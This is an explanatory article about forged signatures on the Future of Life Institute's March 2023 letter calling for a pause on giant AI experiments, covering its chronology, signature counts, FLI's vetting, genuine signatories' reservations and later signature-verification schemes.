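# False Signatures on the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" Letter

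## What was the pause letter, and how did people sign it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, two weeks earlier. Anyone could add a name through FLI's website, and thousands of people did. For a short time the list also included people who had never signed, among them Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

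### The text and its authors

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to bind every major developer. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, open to independent audit, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing models more accurate and reliable. FLI also called on policymakers to provide regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

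Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter does not define a model's "power" or give a method for verifying a pause. FLI partly addressed this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of power.

FLI was founded in 2014. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was its president when the letter came out, and Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier helped found Skype. FLI had collected signatures before, for the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which are hosted on its website and which more than 5,000 scientists signed by FLI's count. FLI's link to Elon Musk drew the most comment. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described FLI as funded and advised by Musk, and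 Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported a $10 million gift from him in 2015. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk did not help draft the letter.

According to FLI's FAQ, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. They could sign it as written or decline, and some signed with reservations.

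Readers could easily mistake the researchers cited in the letter's footnotes for signatories. Reuters counted twelve pieces of research that FLI had cited in support of its warning about profound risks. Some of the researchers, including Russell and Tegmark, had signed the letter. Others had not, and several of them, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, publicly attacked it. Tegmark replied that by citing people, FLI claimed only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not that they supported the letter.

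### Two routes onto the list

Signatures on a letter are evidence of who shares its view, and journalists treated this letter's signatures that way. The headline of Kahn's article in Fortune consists of two famous names and a number. FLI used the list in the same way. After describing the "huge undercurrent of concern" that the letter had given voice to, it counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signers. Such a list can mislead if someone named on it does not hold the view, or if the total includes entries that nobody has checked.

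People got onto the signatory list in two ways. The first was by personal invitation. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two MIT students who surveyed early signatories for a course, reports that FLI approached top researchers and people in industry individually and had hundreds of signatures weeks before publication. That was probably about two weeks, unless FLI first circulated a version that did not mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released only two weeks before the letter came out. Struckman and Kupiec thought these experts' names gave the letter the credibility that made it famous.

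The second route was a form on FLI's website, open to anybody. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, Akhil (2023) urged the organisation's about 25,000 subscribers to sign the letter and share it with friends, family and colleagues. The form is still there in 2026, along with an email address for anyone listed by mistake.

FLI had been in contact with invited signatories before their names went up. When someone typed a name into a public form, FLI had to check afterwards that the signature was real, by writing to the person named or finding a public statement. In the first hours, FLI did not do this reliably enough to keep false signatures off the page.

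The best-known genuine signatories were Musk, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which was itself building generative models. Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture, the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp and the psychologist Gary Marcus also signed. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) named several philosophers, including Seth Lazar and Huw Price. In TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) reported that at least four Google employees appeared on the list, three of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind, but warned that the magazine had not been able to verify every signature.

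Sources other than FLI confirmed some of these signatures. Mila, Bengio's own institute, announced his in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Marcus explained his reasons to TIME and in a blog post quoted in NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Gorrell's article for the newsletter Pirate Wires, *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reports that Reuters reporter Krystal Hu confirmed Musk and Mostaque. For Harari, Gorrell had only Tegmark's assurance. Journalists were checking names one at a time within a day of publication, which suggests they had little trust in the list as it stood.

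### The date on the letter and the day it appeared

The letter bears the date 22 March 2023. The public first saw it about six days later.

In between, FLI had placed the letter under embargo, an arrangement in which journalists receive a text early and agree not to publish before a set time. WIRED's reporters evidently worked from an advance copy, because *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted FLI's central demand with the phrase "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", which is not in the final letter. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was not training GPT-5, and late on 29 March the magazine added a note that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error.

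The embargo did not hold. FLI wrote afterwards that someone had shared the letter on social media too soon, and that people added false names before FLI was ready to publish widely. Gorrell also places the first false signatures before the embargo ended, so the form must have been live, and its entries visible, during the embargo. At the time, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *On the FLI Open Letter* (2023) that the slightly early release might have had something to do with the fake signatures.

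The letter became public on the night of 28 to 29 March. TIME's article is time-stamped 04:01 UTC on Wednesday 29 March, which was one minute past midnight in New York and still Tuesday evening in California. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the text to a discussion forum in *FLI open letter*, a post time-stamped three minutes later. The embargo probably ended at midnight New York time, though FLI gave no hour in its FAQ. Because the release fell around midnight, Vice's reporter wrote that the letter came out on Tuesday, while ProCon's *Tech Leaders and Others Call for Powerful AI Systems Pause* gives the date as 29 March.

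Other writers have mistaken the date on the letter for its release date. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that FLI published it on 22 March, while Reuters was more careful and wrote "dated March 22". FLI has encouraged the mistake. It counted the six months from 22 March in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and Aguirre (2024) began *The Pause Letter*, dated 22 March 2024, with the words "One year ago today". Anthony Aguirre, an FLI officer who dealt with press questions about the false names, was in a position to know the real sequence, so he was presumably marking the letter's official date.

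On the correct chronology, the leak, the first false signatures and their first removals all happened within a day or so around 28 March. The wrong chronology would mean that the list was open to the public for a week before any reporter noticed a problem.

### How many people signed?

Published signature totals for the letter range from about 1,000 to more than 50,000 and do not rise steadily. The second-to-last entry in the table comes from a copy of FLI's page that Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* saved in February 2026.

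| Date of the count | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023, at night | over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,000 | Perrigo; Hendrix |
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Kahn |
| 30 March 2023 | 1,380 | ProCon |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil, for FLI |
| Spring 2023, less than two months after 22 March | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
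| September 2023 | more than 30,000 | FLI |
| March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre, for FLI |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Longterm Wiki |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | FLI |

The oddest pair of counts is from 31 March, when Reuters reported 1,800 signatures and FLI's newsletter reported 30,000. Vice also printed "more than 30,000" in an article from the letter's first week. That figure was probably in the original article, because there is no correction notice and FLI was giving out the same number by that Friday.

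The most likely explanation is that Reuters counted the names displayed on the letter's page, while the newsletter counted all the names FLI had received. FLI posted a notice on the page, which Gorrell copied when it showed just over 1,100 names. Because of high demand, FLI wrote, "we are still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance on the letter" so that vetting could catch up. From then on, the number of names received could be much higher than the number displayed. Fortune (2023) mentioned on 30 March that new signatures were still being vetted.

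This is an inference, since neither Reuters nor FLI explained what its figure measured. FLI's tally of 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors weakly supports it, because few people are both and the two groups together far exceed the Reuters total. However, the tally comes from an FAQ that FLI published on 31 March and kept revising, so it may be from a later day.

The false names that reporters saw in that first week would therefore have been in a list of between one and two thousand, where a reader could find them by scrolling. Comparing them with the 30,000 would make them look rarer than they were on the page. Nobody has published a count of false entries among the names that FLI received but never displayed.

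The 50,000 figure is harder to account for. Struckman and Kupiec cited only the letter itself for it, and about four months later FLI claimed only "more than 30,000". Perhaps the students had a count of raw submissions, while FLI's later statements covered only names that had passed its checks. In that case, the 30,000 of March 2023 and the 30,000 of September would be counts of different things. No source confirms this.

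The signature count on FLI's page also fell by 1,895 between February and August 2026, although the form was still open to new signers. FLI has given no reason. Some people may have asked to be removed, or FLI may have deleted duplicates and spam, which it now says it filters out of the signatures on its open letters.

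## Which signatures were false, and what did FLI do about them?

Reporters and readers identified five people whose names somebody else had added to the signatory list: Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the rapper Ja Rule. The names all seem to have been added on 28 or 29 March 2023, and Altman's was added twice. There may have been other false signatures, since FLI does not appear to have published a list of the entries it deleted, and one in the name of somebody less famous could have stayed up unnoticed.

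### The five names

The earliest known false signatures were Altman's and Gates's. Both names were at the top of the list before the embargo lifted, according to Gorrell, who emailed FLI about them on the evening of 28 March. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president and board secretary, replied that the two signatures "were fake" and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it learned of them. The other early news reports do not mention Gates, but Aguirre confirmed that his name was there.

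Several newsrooms noticed Altman's signature. Perrigo wrote that it appeared briefly on the list. Bloomberg journalists reported that it was there on Tuesday night, 28 March, and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who denied that he had signed (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2023). Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* that an FLI spokesperson also told Reuters that Altman had not signed.

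Altman's name mattered more than the others because of what the letter asked for. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so a halt on training anything more powerful would have affected OpenAI first, and Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. The advance text also described GPT-5 as already in training, in a phrase quoted in WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. A reader who saw Altman's name under that text could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's chief executive was confirming that GPT-5 existed and wanted work on it to end. Neither was true. Altman later complained about the early version and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time".

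Altman would also have been the only signatory from OpenAI. Fortune, Vice and Perrigo reported that nobody at the company had signed, although people at Google DeepMind and Microsoft were on the list.

LeCun's was another believable name. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio, who did sign. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed the letter and did not support it. Each tweet's ID number encodes the time it was posted, and the number for his denial gives 02:55 UTC on 29 March (10:55 p.m. on 28 March in New York), 66 minutes before the time stamp on TIME's article. His name must therefore have been on the page while the letter was still under embargo. A commenter in an online forum discussion of the denial said that FLI had already deleted the entry.

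Xi's signature probably didn't fool anyone for long. A forum reader copied the entry, which gave his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China", called him chairman of the Chinese Communist Party and listed three foreign decorations. Another reader pointed out that Xi does hold those decorations, so whoever typed the entry had taken some care over it. Vice also listed Xi among the people impersonated. No report gives a time for the entry. The first reader posted the copy after the letter was public, which suggests that the entry was still on display then, but the reader may have copied it earlier.

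Gorrell's article is the only source for the last two incidents, which happened after the embargo lifted. Altman's name went back up as the letter spread on Twitter. Then, on 29 March, Ja Rule "seems to have appeared" at the top of the list. Gorrell took this as a reference to a routine by the comedian Dave Chappelle about a television channel that sought Ja Rule's opinion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bloomberg reporters saw Altman's name on Tuesday night, but this doesn't confirm that it came back. Midnight in New York was nine in the evening in California, so they could have seen either the first entry or the second.

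### What FLI vouched for

FLI responded over about three days, and its assurances did not all cover the same people.

| When | Where FLI gave the assurance | What FLI said it had done |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March, evening | Aguirre's email to Gorrell | Removed Altman and Gates, tightened vetting |
| 29 March | Aguirre's comment to Bloomberg, in Carrier Management | Verified the "top signatories", but not the whole list |
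| 29 March | Notice on the letter's page, copied by Gorrell | Verified the signatures "near the top of the list" |
| First week | Reply to Vice | Verified all signatories through direct communication |
| 31 March | FAQ by the Future of Life Institute | Improved its process, so that names "on top of the list" are genuine |

The first assurance failed within hours, if Gorrell is right about Altman's return. FLI then paused the display of new names, attributing the pause to "high demand" in a notice that did not mention forgeries. Tristan Harris, who had signed the letter, was executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose spokesperson gave Bloomberg more detail. The spokesperson said that a person now had to review each new signature before it went up, and that FLI had vetted all the high-profile signatories by communicating with them directly.

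Only FLI's reply to Vice covers all signatories, and it is hard to reconcile with the other statements. Aguirre had told Bloomberg that verifying the whole list "exceeds our capacity", and the list was growing fast. Vice's sentence follows several well-known names, and the words it quotes, "independently verified through direct communication", closely resemble what the Center for Humane Technology's spokesperson said about high-profile signatories. FLI probably also meant only high-profile signatories when it answered Vice, and either FLI or Vice left out that qualification.

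So FLI vouched for the names near the top but never defined where the top ended. One forum reader took it to mean about forty names, and another objected that FLI had certainly not checked the top forty when the letter first went up. Gorrell's account supports the objection, since Gorrell saw Altman, Gates and apparently Ja Rule at the top of the list. Either the page placed some new entries there automatically or somebody at FLI moved famous names up before checking them. Either way, on 28 March and for at least part of 29 March, a high position did not prove that FLI had checked a name. The assurance in FLI's FAQ is more credible, since it came two days later and the known false names all date from before it.

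A few prominent people's signatures could be verified without relying on FLI. The Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Mostaque also told Bloomberg that he had. Tegmark vouched for Bengio and Harari, but only Harari's signature depended on Tegmark's word. Bengio's institute had announced Bengio's signature, and Bengio defended the pause at a press conference on 29 March. The computer scientist Peter Stone and Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, discussed the letter with WIRED as signatories, and Simeon Campos of the start-up SaferAI told TIME why he had signed.

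### Was the leak to blame?

FLI said in its FAQ that it had "verification challenges" because the embargoed letter leaked before FLI was prepared to publish it widely.

The timing supports part of this. Altman, Gates and LeCun were all on the list before midnight in New York. But Ja Rule's name appeared, and Altman's reappeared, after the embargo had lifted and after Aguirre had told Gorrell that the vetting was tighter. FLI did not address either of these later signatures in the FAQ.

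FLI's explanation is also incomplete, because a leak accounts for how pranksters found the form early but not for why a name typed into it went straight onto a public page. FLI could answer that it had planned to have checks running by the launch and that the leak came a few hours too soon, and its words about not yet being prepared can be read that way. But then the checks should have worked after midnight, and the return of Altman's name is evidence that they did not. Most likely, the leak made the trouble start earlier and made it worse, since FLI had to deal with it on the night of the launch, but the form would have let false names through whenever the public found it.

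FLI had run open letters before and should have known the risk. On the signatories page of an earlier AI letter, the Future of Life Institute (2016) says that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a member of its vetting team. Some signatories also have a link to a public declaration that they signed. The page links to FLI material from 2025, so FLI may have written this description after the false signatures on the pause letter. If the procedure was already in place in March 2023, FLI failed to apply it to the pause letter.

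### Deleting false names or holding names back

In the first hours, the form displayed names immediately, and FLI deleted false ones as they came to light. Genuine supporters could see their names at once, but FLI could only remove false signatures that somebody recognised, and by then other people may have seen them, as happened with LeCun's. Deleting an entry also didn't stop anyone from entering the same name again, which is presumably how Altman's name reappeared.

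Organisers can instead check names before displaying them. In a forum discussion of the pause letter, one of the two organisers of an earlier petition, which asked the *New York Times* not to print the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander, described doing this. One of the two read each name before it appeared. If that person had doubts, the name stayed off the page until they had both discussed it or thought about it longer. They looked at new submissions only every hour or two, so names went up in batches through the day. The organiser said this had kept a number of fake names off the page.

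The same organiser recommended that FLI check prominent signers by email, and estimated that this would delay their names by 6 to 48 hours. Readers could then trust that all the names were real.

A volunteer who reads the entries will quickly catch a misspelt Xi Jinping but might well miss a false entry for LeCun, because a leading AI researcher is the sort of person who signs a letter about AI. To catch a plausible forgery, somebody has to contact the person named or find a public statement.

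The number of signatures made checking them difficult for FLI, so Aguirre's remark about capacity is believable for the whole list. If a reviewer needed one minute per entry, checking the roughly 1,100 names displayed on 29 March would take about 18 hours, which a few people could manage in a day. Checking the more than 30,000 that Vice reported would take at least 500 hours, and contacting each signer directly would take far longer.

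It is a weaker excuse for the first night. FLI had gathered hundreds of signatures by invitation before publication, including those of most of the experts reporters cared about. It could have launched with only those names, collected the public's signatures without displaying them, and added them over the following days. Even a 48-hour delay in listing a well-known person who signed late would have done FLI little harm. FLI adopted roughly this arrangement on 29 March, after the false names had already made the news.

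Holding names back also annoys supporters. When the organisers of another public statement did this, one sympathiser complained that they could not verify and publish more than a few hundred names, and offered to find volunteers. Somebody helping the organisers replied that a team had been working on the signatures since the launch, and that one of the main obstacles was deciding who met the bar for having their name published. Reviewers thus have to judge whether signatories are notable enough to be listed as well as whether they are real, and judging notability can slow down verification.

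### How later letters checked names

FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement soon had so many signatures that it was impractical for a small staff to check them. The count had passed 65,000 when FLI published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and FLI now gives a total of 134,015.

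To catch fake signatures, the signing platform on the statement's website has signers check one another. Its operators, funded by FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, write that more signatures give people more opportunities to create fake accounts and undermine a letter. Signers can link their social media accounts to help show who they are. Other signers use those accounts and the sign-up details to judge whether the person is real, and automatic filters remove some fake and inappropriate entries.

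To combine these judgements, the platform adapts a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2016 for networks in which people rate each other. It gives everyone a "goodness" score and a "fairness" score. Goodness is the average of the ratings a person receives, weighted by each rater's fairness. A rater's fairness falls as their ratings get further from the goodness scores of the people they rated. Because each score depends on the other, a computer recalculates both in turn until they stop changing. Someone who keeps vouching for obvious fakes therefore loses influence over everyone else's score.

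A second calculation determines which signers appear at the top. Signers rate how notable other signers are, and the platform combines their ratings using a technique based on 2013 work by Chen and colleagues, which builds one ranking from many comparisons between two items and estimates how reliable each judge is. A place near the top means that other signers consider the person notable, but it does not show that the signature is authentic. In 2023, a place near the top was supposed to mean that FLI had contacted the person.

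This kind of checking can handle large numbers of signatories, but a group of fake accounts could rate each other as genuine. Few ratings are also available in the first hours after a launch, when most of the trouble with the pause letter occurred.

Mathematicians used a more conventional method for the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI in mathematics. According to its *Sign the Declaration* page, signers must pass one of two checks before their names appear on the public list. They can log in with ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent identifier, or click a single-use link that the organisers email to them and that expires after 20 minutes. In the *Signatories* list, which had 4,443 names, a badge next to each name shows which check the person passed, either "ORCID" or "verified email".

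An emailed link would have stopped anyone from signing as Altman with his OpenAI address, because the link would have gone to him, but a prankster could still have signed with a new mailbox in Altman's name. Badges help with this problem because they show the domain of an academic address, so readers can give those signatures more weight. ORCID has a similar limit, because people register themselves and a login shows only that the signer controls the profile.

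Anyone can also report an impersonation on the Leiden Declaration's *Report* page, anonymously if they like. A moderator reviews the report, usually within a few days, and the name is not removed automatically. This protects genuine signatories from opponents who might report them to get them removed, but it also means a forgery that gets through could stay up for days.

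## Did genuine signatories withdraw their support?

At least one signatory withdrew his support. Ken Holstein, who taught human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked for his name to be removed a day after signing. Journalists do not seem to have named anyone else who did this. Others whom the press described as retreating had either criticised the letter but stayed on the list or never signed it.

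Reports that signatories were backing away from the letter began in its first week. Vice wrote that signatories had "walked back their positions", and other coverage said some had backed out altogether. Strictly, a withdrawal is a genuine signatory's request to be removed from the list. Many signatories publicly disagreed with parts of the text without asking to be removed.

### Holstein's request

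WIRED updated *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* at 10:40 p.m. on 29 March to say that Holstein had asked to be removed from the letter. If he asked a day after signing, he must have signed by about 28 March, when the letter was still under embargo or had only just come out.

According to WIRED, Holstein withdrew his support because scientists had started to debate which demands were best to make at that moment. He was still worried about the speed of AI development, and said in the same article that the field was in a "move fast and break things" phase and that regulators might not be able to keep up. WIRED did not report whether FLI removed his name.

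Other signatories may have withdrawn quietly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes on the letter's page that the email address for mistaken entries is also open to signatories with "other concerns", which would cover a change of mind. FLI has not published a count of such requests, so press reports of more than one withdrawal could be accurate. Those reports could also stem partly from the false signatures, because anyone who had seen LeCun's name on the list might have thought he was changing his mind when he announced that he had not signed.

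### Marcus and Mostaque

Vice gave two examples of signatories with doubts, Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque. It quoted Marcus telling Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right".

Marcus had held that view from the start. On the day the letter came out, he announced on his blog that he had signed it but had not helped draft it, and that there were "things to fuss over". He asked what exactly counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and how anyone would know, given that OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. He still supported what he saw as the spirit of the letter, that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits. In a later post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, he again called the letter imperfect but did not withdraw his support, adding that he had promoted the letter as well as signed it and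 that much of the criticism was "off base".

Mostaque's case is less clear. He told WIRED that it was time to put commercial priorities aside and "take a pause for the good of everyone". But Vice quoted a tweet in which he wrote that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea and didn't agree with everything in the letter, though it contained "some interesting things". This reservation is more serious than any of Marcus's because the pause was the letter's central demand. The two statements are compatible if Mostaque wanted a pause of a different length or kind. If he changed his mind between them, "walked back" would be a fair description. Vice didn't date the tweet, and still listed him among the notable signatories in the same article.

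Other signatories also had reservations. Peter Stone, a computer scientist, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He signed because GPT-4 came out before researchers or the public had had time to learn how people might use and misuse ChatGPT. Another signatory, an engineer at a large technology company who was not authorised to speak to the press, doubted that a six-month pause would be long enough.

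### Signing without expecting a pause

Some signatories wanted a pause but did not think they would get one. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed to alert the public, and that the discussion was worth starting "even if the hope is slim". He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the unexpected acceleration in AI and the commercial competition that followed ChatGPT had changed his mind.

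Bengio, whom FLI had consulted while writing the letter, also set limits on what his signature meant. He wrote that signing a letter on one subject did not bind him to his co-signers' other statements, and that he disagreed with much of the writing on long-term risks under the name of "long-termism". He wanted to weigh such risks by their probability, without setting aside harm to people alive today. He described himself as fundamentally optimistic about technology "despite what this letter may suggest".

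Musk made a similar admission on 16 June 2023 at VivaTech, a technology conference in France. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that Musk said he had not expected anybody to agree to the pause but had wanted to put his view on record. He still supported a pause, and at the same event he repeated his call for strong regulation. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had also not expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models.

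None of these three should count as having withdrawn, because people can want something they think is unlikely, and they often sign petitions that ask for more than they expect to get. Some of the less famous signatories had a different doubt, about whether a pause was the right thing to ask for.

### The survey of early signatories

The best evidence on the less famous names is the paper by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, the two MIT students. They emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses, then nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, expecting that a message from an MIT address would at least reach the inbox. They asked for a half-hour interview and offered two online questionnaires, one very short, to people who had no time to talk. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (about 26%), and spoke to 21 people. Most of the exchanges were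 in late April and early May 2023.

Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. More than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or not the right step, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected a pause.

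Some signatories disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request and gave the wrong reasons for it. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

Other signatories backed the pause itself. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, a software researcher, wanted more than FLI had asked for. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to try.

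The people who rejected most of the text signed it mainly to draw attention to the subject. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders, including people in industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates saw that the letter could have public impact "given the main signatories". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, since he did not believe a thousand signatures would make a difference by themselves. Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Every signatory who took part agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

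Struckman and Kupiec's survey was not peer reviewed, and they called the sample exceptionally small and its bias "unabashed". About three quarters of the people they contacted did not reply, and signatories with complicated feelings about the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with it. The quotations show that some early signatories rejected most of the text, but not what share of all signatories did.

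The survey is also poorly suited to finding withdrawals. The students recruited signatories about a month after publication, so they could easily have missed anyone who had already been removed from the list, as Holstein had asked to be.

The students' study provides a rough check for false signatures, because they wrote directly to people on the list. They reported no reply from anyone who denied having signed. One contributor, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed, which they disclosed. They did not explain how they came to interview him, but he was an adjunct professor at their university, and nothing suggests that his name was ever on the list.

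That leaves at most 36 signatories and no reported denials, which is mildly reassuring. But even a random sample of 36 from a list with 8% false names would produce no denials about one time in twenty. This sample also wasn't random, since it came from the early names, which FLI had taken the most trouble over, and the students contacted these signatories weeks after FLI had deleted the known forgeries.

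### The cited researchers

The four critics who drew the most attention that week, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had not signed the letter, so they had no signatures to withdraw. FLI had cited their work in a footnote. Reuters wrote in its headline that AI experts "disown" the campaign, a word that suggests they had once belonged to it.

The footnote supports the letter's opening sentence, in which FLI wrote that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". It first cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Bender complained that FLI had misused the paper. In tweets quoted by Vice, she wrote that she and her co-authors had warned against a rush to ever larger models, but that the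 risks they described were the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, never AI becoming too powerful.

Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. Dori-Hacohen had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so.

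Tegmark replied that a citation claimed a researcher's support only for the sentence in question. That is a good answer to anyone who mistook the footnote for a list of supporters, but a weaker one to Bender, because she objected to that sentence. FLI could say that it was using "human-competitive" loosely, since a few lines later it described existing systems as already becoming human-competitive at general tasks. On that reading, the sentence covers systems like GPT-4, and the research on current harms is relevant to it. The cited researchers evidently did not read it that way, and FLI had asked signatories for their agreement but had not asked them.

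Not every researcher cited in the letter objected. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents and that it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would be devastating if they happened.

The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a joint response by four researchers published on 31 March, calls for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, it agrees with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but says they are overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype".

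These people's opinions of the letter did not reliably predict whether they signed it. The four non-signatories accepted several of its proposals, while Vardi, who signed, disagreed with nearly all of it. Mitchell and Marcus both complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, but only Marcus signed.

### How much agreement a signature implied

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) used a single question in its FAQ to address both signatories who had "hedged" and people who "claim they never signed". This grouped Marcus, who had signed with reservations, with LeCun, whose name somebody else had entered. On the hedging, FLI replied that not all signatories agreed completely with the letter, said "that's OK", and added that it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible.

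That is a fair reply for most of the signatories described here, since few people would sign a joint letter if they had to agree with every sentence. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the MIT students that signers weigh up a document and ask whether they share its sentiment "on average". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who discussed the letter on his blog, expected little more agreement than that. He remarked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of the signers he knew probably agreed with each other about little else.

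The reply does not apply to Vardi or Baeza-Yates. FLI put the call for a six-month pause at the top of the page, and the list could not show that a signatory thought it was the wrong request. Their signatures were genuine, but it would have been a mistake to count them as two votes for a pause. It is safer to read a signature as evidence that the signer was worried about the pace of AI development and wanted the public or governments to take notice. The signatures were also not all independent judgements, since the famous names already on the letter helped persuade Baeza-Yates to sign.

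A shorter text leaves less room for this kind of doubt. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause and sets no deadline, so a signer has only one claim to accept or reject. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. Altman, whose signature on the pause letter was false, did sign this one.

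## Did the false signatures damage the letter's credibility?

The false signatures made some people distrust the whole list of signatories in the letter's first week, and several news outlets treated the forgeries as part of a wider controversy. There is little evidence of lasting harm. In April 2023 a large opinion poll and a group of European lawmakers cited the letter without mentioning the forgeries, and the letter's best-known critics mostly objected to its contents.

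### Reactions in the first week

Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they were "shocked" by some of the names. They found the list "basically impossible to vet" and "didn't trust any of it". For these readers, the forgeries also made the genuine signatures less valuable, since anyone who knew that Altman's name was false had reason to question whether Mostaque's was real. Gorrell did not name these people or say how many there were, and they spoke within about a day of the first false entries. Perrigo's warning that TIME could not verify every signature brought a milder version of the same doubt to a much larger audience.

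Commenters on an online forum expected the harm to go further. One argued that FLI had deleted LeCun's entry too late, after he had heard about it and most of the reputational damage was done. Another thought that the letter would antagonise researchers who build AI systems, and that accepting names without checking them would probably make the reaction worse. A third thought the letter's main benefit would be headlines reporting that industry leaders agreed. If so, false names threatened that benefit.

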